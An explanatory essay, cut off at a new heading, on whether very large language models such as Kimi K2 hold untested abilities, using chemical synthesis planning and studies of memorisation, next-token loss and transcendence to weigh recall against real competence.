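# Whether a Trillion-Parameter Language Model Has Hidden Capabilities, with Chemistry as the Test Case

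## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, given the text so far. The resulting models also translate, write software and answer questions about chemistry, although nobody set them these tasks during this training. Researchers disagree about how extensive these abilities are and how many remain undiscovered.

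Planning how to make a complicated molecule is a useful test case. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro the structure of a compound closely related to Okaramine M, a natural product. The planning system they had built around Gemini arrived at much the same plan for making the compound as one that chemists had published in June 2025. Google states that the model's training cutoff is January 2025, meaning that its training data includes nothing published after that date. Very large models may have many abilities of this kind that no test has yet shown. Alternatively, their competence may be shallow, based on recall and familiar patterns, and would fail on material further from the training text.

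### Language models

A model processes text as tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. The model card for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. At each position in a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This is called next-token prediction. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows. The average prediction error is the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

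A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier Moonshot model, gives a total of 1.04 trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 384 separate blocks, called experts, and a routing component selects 8 of them for each token. K2 therefore uses about 32 billion parameters, or about 3 percent of the total, for each prediction. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a successor of the same kind with 2.8 trillion parameters. The term "trillion-parameter model" usually refers to the number of parameters a model stores, which can be far larger than the number it uses for a given token.

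| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | about 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Experts to choose from | 384 | 896 |
| Experts selected per token | 8 | 16 |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |

Developers call this first stage pretraining and its product a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, so it doesn't consistently respond to a question with an answer. Post-training is all the training that follows. For K2, Moonshot first trained the base model on demonstrations of good answers, many of which were drafted by other models. Training on demonstrations is usually called supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The rewarded tasks included mathematics problems and questions from science and engineering.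 The K3 announcement (Kimi, 2026) also mentions supervised fine-tuning, and the K3 report emphasizes reinforcement learning.

The scores of finished models therefore reflect both pretraining and post-training. After post-training, K2 scored 75.1 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and K3 scored 93.5 percent. Neither figure shows how much of the result came from predicting text and how much from later practice on questions with known answers. The same is true of the other leading models, which are also post-trained. Moonshot released both the base and post-trained versions of K2, so outside researchers can at least compare them, though whether post-training reveals abilities or creates them is disputed. Even K2's pretraining text was partly designed for teaching. Moonshot used a language model to rephrase factual passages in varied styles and to rewrite mathematical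 documents as study notes.

### Molecules and syntheses

Chemists often give molecules to computers in SMILES, a notation for writing a structure as a line of characters. Aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Each C or c is a carbon atom and each O an oxygen atom. The hydrogen atoms are omitted here because they can be inferred. An equals sign marks a double bond, and parentheses enclose a side branch. Lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring like that of benzene, and the two 1s show where the ring closes. Starting at the other end of the molecule gives `O=C(O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, which is equally correct. Although a chemist recognises both strings as the same substance, a language model receives them as different sequences of tokens.

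Forward reaction prediction means naming the main product of a reaction from its starting materials. For instance, salicylic acid and acetic anhydride give aspirin. Retrosynthesis works backwards from a target molecule to simpler precursors. In aspirin, an ester group joins two parts, so a chemist can trace the molecule back to salicylic acid and a source of the smaller part. Suppliers sell salicylic acid, so the planning can stop there. If they didn't, the chemist could go back one more step, to phenol and carbon dioxide. A route is the complete sequence of reactions from obtainable materials to the target.

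A forward problem usually has one main answer, while retrosynthesis has many, and each choice affects the others. A step that looks sensible in isolation can leave a precursor that is very hard to make. Researchers therefore need a rule for when a plan counts as complete. Armstrong and colleagues count a target as solved when every starting material in the route appears in a stock list of about 39.7 million purchasable compounds. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rachel*, require a finished route and independent evidence of a source for every starting material. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working inside their planning environment, met this condition for 24 of 25 difficult targets, most of which came from studies that appeared after the model's reported cutoff. Li and colleagues state explicitly that such a route is a plan rather than a laboratory synthesis, and some of its reactions might not work.

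Aspirin would be a poor test of either explanation, because its synthesis appears many times in any training set that covers a large part of the internet. A better test would use molecules whose synthesis routes could not have been in the training data.

### A route published after the cutoff

Okaramine M nearly meets this requirement. Armstrong and colleagues used SynthEx, a system that runs Gemini in several roles. One copy proposes strategies, while others write out the route, look for faulty steps and repair them. The plan joins two building blocks derived from the amino acid tryptophan. Each carries an indole, a pair of fused rings with a reactive carbon atom. In the key step, a five-carbon prenyl group attaches to this carbon on one of the indoles, and a nearby nitrogen atom then closes a new ring. A bulky silicon group makes the other indole less reactive, which directs the reaction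 to the intended half of the molecule.

The published synthesis has the same key step, but SynthEx attached the silicon group at the start, which might avoid a mixture of products that the chemists' order of steps could produce. Armstrong and colleagues have not tested this idea in the laboratory.

Armstrong and colleagues treat the case as reasonable evidence against recall, but not as proof. Gemini had no web access during the work. But a documented cutoff describes the pretraining text, and companies often use more recent material in post-training without disclosing it. The target molecule was also probably in the training data, along with discussions of how organisms make it. Armstrong and colleagues think that knowing the structure does little to help find a route, which seems right, although an account of the biological pathway could well suggest which bonds to form. They also judged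 the match by comparing the two routes on paper. For Melonine, another natural product whose syntheses appeared after the cutoff, SynthEx proposed a different route from the published one, and a co-author whose group had worked on the molecule judged it feasible.

### Three meanings of "beyond the training objective"

The phrase "an ability beyond the training objective" can mean at least three things when applied to the Okaramine M plan. Much of the disagreement about hidden capabilities comes from switching between these meanings.

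It can mean that the task was never an explicit part of training. This is true of nearly everything a base model does, since the only task in pretraining is predicting the next token. Both sides accept this, and it doesn't resolve their disagreement by itself. For a post-trained model it is often false. K2's reinforcement learning, for example, included science questions.

Novelty can also mean that the answer was not in the training data, which Armstrong and colleagues try to ensure with the cutoff date. This kind of novelty is a matter of degree, because a new route may consist entirely of reactions that appear in thousands of older papers, and only their choice and order may be new. Under the shallow-competence hypothesis, the model succeeds less often as the answer becomes more novel in this sense, meaning further from what the model has seen.

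The phrase can also mean that no test has yet shown the ability. This sense describes what people know, which can change even if the model doesn't. Gemini's ability to help plan the Okaramine M synthesis was hidden in this sense until Armstrong and colleagues tried it. The hidden-capability hypothesis is about abilities of this kind.

As usually stated, the two hypotheses do not strictly contradict each other, because a model might have thousands of untested abilities that are all forms of recall. They conflict only if the hidden-capability hypothesis also includes the claim that the untested abilities work on problems whose answers were not in the training data.

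### Capability and performance

Any claim about hidden capabilities depends on distinguishing what a model did on one test from its capabilities, meaning what it can do under some reasonable way of asking. Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between performance and competence in people, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate it for language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student's test score can misrepresent their competence if they cheat or panic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that a single success or failure does not settle whether a machine has a capacity.

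Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the point with a study of grammar by Hu and Frank. A tester can show a model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better. The model then needs to make an explicit judgment about language as well as be sensitive to grammar. The tester can remove that extra demand by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities gave different and often better results. SMILES can create a similar difficulty in chemistry. Armstrong and colleagues regard reactions that a model writes directly in SMILES as unreliable, so they had Gemini list the bonds to break and form, then used ordinary software to work out the resulting molecules. A test that required SMILES might have marked a sound plan as a failure.

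There is an obvious danger here. If a defender can blame every failure on the way of asking, no result could ever count against a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) guards against this by defining a capability as behaviour that stays stable over many questions and prompts:

average of m(q, p) ≥ τ

Here q is a question from a chosen set, p is a prompt from a chosen set, m measures success, and τ is a baseline, such as the score from guessing. The average must stay well above the baseline even when the wording changes slightly. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening in the network's internal activity) brings it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because elicitation, the search for ways to bring out an existing ability, often includes a little training.

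*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies a similar idea to single problems, sorting them by the model's probability of success. A problem counts as out of the model's reach if that probability is practically zero, and as within its stable capability if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The model solves problems between these levels only now and then, so one correct answer may be a lucky guess. A single route that matches a published synthesis is hard to place on this scale without repeated runs.

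A model can give stable answers just by recalling them. A lookup table of sums would give stable answers to every sum it contains, but Millière and Rathkopf deny that the table is competent at addition, because it cannot handle a new sum. A set of questions can establish more than shallow competence only if it includes some that the model could not have memorised.

### Two hypotheses and a view between them

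In testable form, the hidden-capability hypothesis is that the weights of a very large model contain many abilities that ordinary tests miss and that these abilities work on unfamiliar problems. If so, better prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts or light training should raise scores substantially, and the gains should carry over to new molecules and rare reactions. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a result consistent with this hypothesis. Its developers pretrained a model on text and images together, then fine-tuned it on text alone, and the model began to reason about images. Adding human-designed visual demonstrations made it generalise worse. The report suggests that joint pretraining had already linked images to text. That is plausible, since the fine-tuning contained no images, but the text examples may also have taught general reasoning habits that the model could apply to images.

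The shallow-competence hypothesis holds that the model succeeds through recall or surface patterns. If so, it should be more accurate on familiar material than on unfamiliar material of the same difficulty, and better elicitation should help mostly where the model already had something to recall. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested similar predictions in *Embers of Autoregression*. They expected a system trained on next-word prediction to do better when the task, the input and the correct output are common in text, even where only a fixed rule should matter. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It reversed sequences of words with 97 percent accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was not.

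These numbers are for models from 2023, and current systems may do far better on the same exercises. The method of holding difficulty fixed and varying only familiarity still applies. McCoy and colleagues also claim less than the full hypothesis. A pure lookup table would not reach 53 percent accuracy on unlikely sentences.

On an intermediate view, competence is real but patchy. A model might predict the products of ester formation for molecules it was not trained on and still fail regularly when the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms matters. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) provides a suitable unit of measurement by defining capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar questions. It treats one failed item as an observation that may come from unclear wording or a fault in reading the answer. Studies of small networks also make the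 view mechanically plausible. Millière and Rathkopf cite work on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which one network can contain a general method alongside a more limited one that interferes with it.

If the patchy view is right, the model's success within a strong group of problems should extend to new examples and hold when the problems are reworded, which should not happen under the shallow hypothesis. Within a weak group, no prompt or tool should help much, however well the model does on neighbouring problems, and that would count against the broader claim of hidden capability. An average score over all of chemistry could be the same under any of the three views.

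## What learning to predict text rewards

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so any chemical ability in a base model must either have made some tokens easier to predict or have developed alongside something that did.

### The loss in bits

*A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model as a system that estimates the joint probability of a whole sequence of tokens. The model does this one token at a time, and the probability of the sequence is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The average of that sum, with the sign reversed, is the cross-entropy loss:

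L = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for a probability of 1/4, 10 bits for 1/1,024, and 0 bits for a probability of 1. Training software usually uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

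The loss cannot fall to zero, because earlier text rarely determines what follows. The expected cost has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

In this equation, p stands for the true frequencies of the possible continuations and q for the model's probabilities. H(p) is the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor. D(p‖q) is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities, and training can reduce only this part.

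### What a reaction passage is worth

Suppose a patent describes treating 4-aminophenol with one portion of acetic anhydride and then gives the product in SMILES. The anhydride's acetyl group could attach to the nitrogen atom of 4-aminophenol, giving paracetamol, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, or to the oxygen atom, giving `CC(=O)Oc1ccc(N)cc1`. The two strings first differ at the seventh character.

A model that has learned only that products reuse pieces of their starting materials could write most of either string, but it would have to split its probability between N and O at the seventh character. A model that has also learned that the nitrogen reacts more readily can put nearly all its probability on N. Raising the probability of N from 50 to 95 percent lowers the loss on that character by about 0.9 bits. Recall would lower the loss just as much for paracetamol, because its synthesis is so well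 known, but for a compound the model has never seen, it would need something that works like a rule.

The skill that training rewards also depends on the order of the text. Training on a passage that lists the reactants before the product rewards forward reaction prediction, while training on one that names the target before its starting materials rewards something closer to retrosynthesis.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the reward could be. Suppose the product takes 30 tokens to write. A model that relies on surface patterns has a loss of 2 bits per token, or 60 bits in total. A model that works out the correct chemistry has a loss of 0.1 bits per token, or 3 bits in total, which is 57 bits lower. The remaining 3 bits might reflect the many valid ways of writing the same molecule. The first model would write the exact string about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and the second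 about once in eight.

However, if such tokens make up one in 100,000 training tokens, the average loss falls by only 1.9/100,000, or 0.000019 bits per token. The total saving over the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 would be about 295 million bits, but nobody would notice it in the average.

Two models could therefore have the same loss to four decimal places when only one can work out these products. This slightly supports the hidden-capability hypothesis, because a model can acquire a rare skill without a visible change in the loss its developers watch. But because the skill has so little effect on average loss, training also does little to develop it. The model has to use the same weights to predict all the other text, and their capacity is limited. A rare skill is more likely to develop if it shares most of its parts with common ones. For instance, reading a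 molecule's structure helps a model predict names, properties and reactions, so training rewards that ability far more often than it rewards predicting any single type of reaction. If this is right, the model's competence should be patchy, with gaps where a problem needs a part that few other tasks use.

### The argument that prediction has no human ceiling

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) rejected the common objection that a model trained to imitate people, who wrote most of its training text, can never do better than they do. He asked readers to imagine a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder when the numbers are large.

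Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. Scientists know their results because they ran the experiment, whereas a model has to predict a paper's results section from what comes before it. The same is true of the reaction passage, where a chemist identifies the product by running the reaction and analysing the flask's contents, but the model has only the list of reactants. Writers may also spend days revising a text that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

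The argument does seem to show that the loss can keep falling after a model reaches human ability. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering only the claim that a model imitating people cannot surpass them. Several commenters accepted this but objected to his stronger claim that the models' training task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that brains also predict their sensory inputs, and that perfectly predicting the signals in a retina would be just as open-ended as predicting the internet.

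A more serious difficulty is that a model may not learn everything a perfect predictor would need. Another commenter noted that the internet probably contains worked examples of RSA, an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. A perfect predictor would have to break the encryption to complete them, and there is no reason to expect a language model to get that good. Yet the reward would be large, since a 300-digit prime takes roughly 1,000 bits to specify, compared with the 57 bits saved in the reaction example. So the size of the reward does not determine whether a model learns a skill.

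The reward also has to be reachable in small steps, because each training update changes the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. Half of a factoring algorithm is no better than none of it for predicting digits, but partial knowledge of chemistry does help. A model that can only recognise an acid and an amine can predict that an amide bond is likely, which lowers its loss before it has learned anything about solvents or competing reactions. One of Yudkowsky's defenders in the discussion interpreted his claim as being about this direction of improvement rather than the lowest possible loss. On that reading, the argument is much more plausible for chemistry than for cryptography, but it doesn't establish how far training gets.

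Good prediction also does not guarantee good generation. A commenter summarised an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model predicts from human-written text during pretraining but has to build on its own earlier tokens when it generates an answer. If a model writing chess commentary wrongly says that a queen was captured, it will continue as if the queen were gone. Others replied that a model can reread and correct its work, as people do, but they disagreed about how well ChatGPT did this at the time. The problem matters for synthesis planning because one impossible intermediate spoils every later step.

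Yudkowsky's argument also suggests how an ability could stay hidden. He compared the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their mistakes. She makes the same mistakes when she plays that person, even though she is not as error-prone herself. Similarly, a model could have learned the correct product of a reaction and still write the wrong one in a context where a wrong answer is likely. The comparison does not show that models actually do this.

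### Chess models that outplayed their sources

Chess can test the supposed ceiling because ratings measure the strength of both the players and the model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with about 50 million parameters each, on games from the chess site Lichess. The collection held about a billion games from 2023, but each model was trained only on games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The training text gave the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

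To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450 to 1,500, and the one limited to 1,300 reached about 1,500. The model limited to 1,500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

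The gains appeared only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks among the model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as the model's probabilities indicate. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature matters by treating the training data as the work of k players, each equally likely to have supplied any given move. The predictor with the lowest loss then reproduces their average:

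f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Here x is the position, y is a move, and fᵢ gives the probabilities with which player i chooses each move. The average reward from playing this way is the average of the players' rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's. So in this simplified setting, even a perfect predictor sampled at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best player it learned from.

At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote. Suppose several players each find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise each make a different blunder. The best move is then the most likely choice, so a model that always plays the most likely move will play it every time.

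Measurements by Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. They analysed 100 games that the 1,000 model played against the weakest Stockfish level. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. Most of the advantage seems to come from avoiding bad errors at a few important moments.

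Voting works only when the players' mistakes differ. In common positions, players in the 1,000 dataset chose the most varied moves and those in the 1,500 dataset the least varied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the 1,500 model failed, which is reasonable but rests on only three datasets. They also say their results are not evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond a human expert. In chemistry, a model could likewise do better than individual chemists by averaging out their separate mistakes, but it would keep any mistake that most of them share.

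### Combining knowledge from different sources

A model can outperform its sources in ways other than removing their errors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, also studied models that pick the right expert for each question and models that combine facts known to different experts. They used a network of facts about fictional people and places, so the models could not have seen the answers in pretraining. Simulated experts, each with limited knowledge, wrote the training text.

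A small language model trained on text by 100 experts, who each had only 20 percent of the facts right and made independent errors, answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. This is the same voting effect as in chess. When experts shared misconceptions outside their own subjects, voting was no longer reliable, but the model still came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. In one version of this second setup, each expert had just 1 percent of the facts right.

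Combining facts was much harder. Each question required two facts, and no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know where someone was born, while another knew the language of that place. A model with a billion parameters had learned the individual facts almost perfectly, but it answered only 34 percent of these questions. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type, would score 20 percent. Giving the model more examples of two-step questions steadily raised its accuracy, and so did rewording the single facts, which brought it to 37 percent. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose to over 60 percent.

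The Okaramine M plan also combined known reactions in a new order. The results of Abreu and colleagues suggest that next-token training can produce such combinations, but that knowing all the parts is far from enough and that writing out the steps helps a lot. A much bigger model might combine facts better without writing them out, although size helped little in their preliminary experiments. Abreu and colleagues also say that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery, so it would not cover a model that found a method absent from its sources.

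### Form and meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a deeper objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and something outside language, mainly what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that text contains only form, so a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts to reply in place of one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words with objects. Bender and Koller similarly argue that a system that has read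 a great deal of Java code but never seen what any program outputs has no basis for learning to run one.

The Java example suggests a limit to the argument in chemistry, because chemical papers report what happened as well as what chemists did. A paragraph that gives the reactants, product, yield and melting point resembles a program printed with its output. In forward reaction prediction, the answer is a string, and a model can write the right one whether or not it connects "acetic anhydride" with a liquid in a bottle. The chess models never saw a board either, yet they learned to play reasonably well. The objection is stronger for practical questions whose answers people seldom write down, such as how a mixture should look before the next step.

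In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) treats the dependence on text as an advantage, arguing that language makes general reasoning computationally manageable because it records the facts people care about and leaves out most other detail. He estimates that the text of *War and Peace* takes about 3 megabytes, while 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes about 2.5. A larger share of the bits in text than in video therefore concerns things that reasoning can predict. Bender and Koller could accept this and still deny that the model understands what it writes, but the practical issue for the two hypotheses about hidden ability is whether the model answers unfamiliar problems correctly.

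### When the right answer is an improbable string

To explain errors like GPT-4's trouble with reversing unlikely word sequences, McCoy and colleagues used Bayes' rule. It shows why a model might get a task wrong even when the task has only one correct answer:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how likely the output is as text, whatever the input. It makes no difference to a perfect solver, because the first factor is zero for every wrong answer. A model that estimates the first factor imperfectly will favour answers that look like ordinary text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer takes 140 bits to encode as English and a wrong but fluent sentence takes 60. The input then has to provide more than 80 bits of evidence for the correct answer over the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should follow this pattern,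 not that models carry out the calculation.

"Embers of Autoregression" (2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded messages correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent of the time when it was an unlikely string of shuffled words.

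The choice of shift mattered even more. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in online text, and GPT-4 scored at least 50 percent on each of them. It scored below 3 percent on all the others. The procedure is the same in every case, so a person who could manage shifts of 1 and 3 would hardly fail at 2. Other tasks showed similar differences:

| GPT-4 in 2023 | Common version | Rare version |
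|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | shift of 1: 82% | shift of 2: 2% |
| Forming a word from a list | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical: 80% | reverse alphabetical: 32% |

GPT-4 scored 82 percent when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, two terms that appear about equally often in online text. It therefore probably struggled with reverse alphabetical order because that order is rare, rather than because it has a general difficulty with sorting backwards.

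These results support the expectation that next-token training leaves rare skills weak, even when they are similar to common ones. But McCoy and colleagues mostly asked the model for an answer without letting it work through the steps. They say that they were comparing difficulty, and that better prompts could raise the scores. An accuracy of 2 percent under these conditions doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked the capability.

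Later reasoning models, which learn in post-training to write out long chains of steps before answering, did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model formed words from second letters with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for first letters. On the original tests, it scored similarly on common and rare versions.

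The difference returned when the tests became harder. On lists of words that all began with the letter i, o1 was clearly better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It also handled a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the hidden sentence was unlikely. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. Even where accuracy was almost equal, o1 sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version of a task, which suggests that the rare version was harder for it.

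McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect in o1. The model may still favour probable text while it writes its steps, or it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a case that looks like the second. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, decoded a shift cipher correctly but kept writing that its answer might be wrong because the result did not make sense in English. When asked to encode a text with a shift of 3, it wrote correct intermediate steps and then gave a wrong final answer.

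On more complicated ciphers, *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models often made errors in decoding names, which are often hard to predict from the surrounding words, and that no single model did well on every cipher. These tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may have closed much of the gap. In chemistry, the same tendency would make a model favor a common product over an unusual but correct one, and the error would be hard to notice because the wrong molecule would look reasonable.

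## What a trillion parameters add

A larger model can store more of its training data, and it may also have abilities that smaller models lack. The extra storage supports the shallow-competence hypothesis, because the model could succeed on known reactions by recalling them. New abilities would support the hidden-capability hypothesis, especially if they can appear unexpectedly. Researchers have studied both effects, but mostly in models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2.

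### Measuring memorisation

An obvious test of memorisation is whether a model can reproduce a passage from its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that this isn't enough, because a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that particular sum before. They measure compression instead:

memorised bits = H(x) − H(x | model)

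H(x) is the number of bits needed to write down the data x without the model. H(x | model) is the number needed when using the model, which equals the model's loss on x summed over its tokens. In ordinary text, much of the saving comes from having learned the language rather than the particular passage. Morris and colleagues therefore used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and a model could save bits only by storing the string.

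Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The models stored small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total amount stored stopped rising. One model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. On average, the limit was 3.5 bits per parameter when the weights were 16-bit numbers and 3.8 when they were 32-bit numbers. The researchers give 3.6 as their overall estimate and describe it as a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible weights.

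Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier arrived at about 2 bits per parameter by counting facts. They generated biographies of imaginary people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender, which together amount to 47.6 bits per person. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the loss only on the names and facts, then calculated how many bits the weights must hold to achieve that loss. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. None exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit.

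| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had to store | facts in invented biographies | random strings |
| Parameters | 1 million to 500 million | 100,000 to 20 million |
| Bits per parameter | about 2 | about 3.6 |

The two estimates probably differ because the biographies also required the models to learn some English, which the count of facts leaves out. The lower figure may be more relevant to chemistry, where a model has to extract facts from prose.

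Storing a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. In one version of the experiment, every biography kept the same sentences in the same order throughout training. The models could complete those sentences, but Allen-Zhu and Li report that they could answer almost no questions about the facts, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. When the wording of the biographies varied, the models could answer most of the questions. A chemistry model could likewise store a reaction from a single patent but fail to retrieve it when asked how to make the product.

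### Whether the estimates apply to mixture-of-experts models

Morris and colleagues measured only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. K2 uses about 3 percent of its parameters for each token, so it matters whether storage depends on total or active parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by replacing blocks of GPT-2 with 32 smaller experts. The resulting model used 8.8 percent of its parameters for each token. If capacity depended on active parameters, capacity per total parameter would have fallen about elevenfold. It fell by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000 presentations of each fact, and 1.5 with 100. Total parameters are therefore the better basis for estimating capacity. But K2 is sparser than the test model, so its loss may be larger.

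### The storage sum

At 2 bits per parameter, K2's 1.04 trillion parameters could store 2.08 trillion bits, or 260 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, they could store 3.74 trillion bits, or about 470 gigabytes. Dividing by 1.3 to allow for the experts gives a range of 200 to 360 gigabytes.

This is far too little to hold the training text, since it comes to less than a quarter of a bit for each of the 15.5 trillion tokens. It is still much more than smaller models have. Morris and colleagues mention a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the same calculation, that model has about 0.002 bits of storage per token, so K2 has more than 100 times as much.

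Reaction records would take up only a small part of that room. *Training Chemical Plausibility-Aware Large Language Models for Single-Step Retrosynthesis* describes a collection of about 45.6 million "verified" reactions, though "verified" may mean checked by computer rather than in a laboratory. Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues (2026), for example, developed a metric called ChemCensor that scores the chemical plausibility of a proposed reaction. If each record takes 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of uncompressed text, the whole collection would need 45.6 billion bits, or 5.7 gigabytes. That is between 1.2 and 2.2 percent of K2's estimated capacity before any allowance for the experts.

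As far as storage is concerned, recall could therefore explain a model's success on any recorded reaction. Whether the model retains a given reaction depends largely on how often it appeared in training. A famous synthesis appears in textbooks, lectures and thousands of papers, while a routine step in a patent may appear once. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduced more of their training text word for word when they were larger, when the text was duplicated more often and when the prompt quoted more of it.

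Other text also reduces the capacity for useful facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts biographies that appeared too rarely to learn, that capacity fell by a factor of 20 when each useful biography was presented 100 times. If K2 suffered the same loss, starting from 1 bit per parameter, it would have room for only 6.5 gigabytes of useful facts, barely more than the reaction collection alone. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Real documents contain similar cues, such as the standard phrasing of a patent, so a 20-fold loss is unlikely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter but also cites a less generous estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes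 through the data.

A shortage of space can also lead a model to learn rules. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. A model's predictions on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the text exceeded it. This may be because a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to use what the passages have in common. With enough training text, the models were no more likely to complete a passage they had seen than one they hadn't, so their successes no longer depended on memorising individual passages.

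K2's training text far exceeds the model's capacity, so K2 should be under the same pressure. But the pressure applies to the text as a whole, so K2 could still memorise the most common reactions and handle rare ones poorly, in line with the patchy view.

### Recorded and possible chemistry

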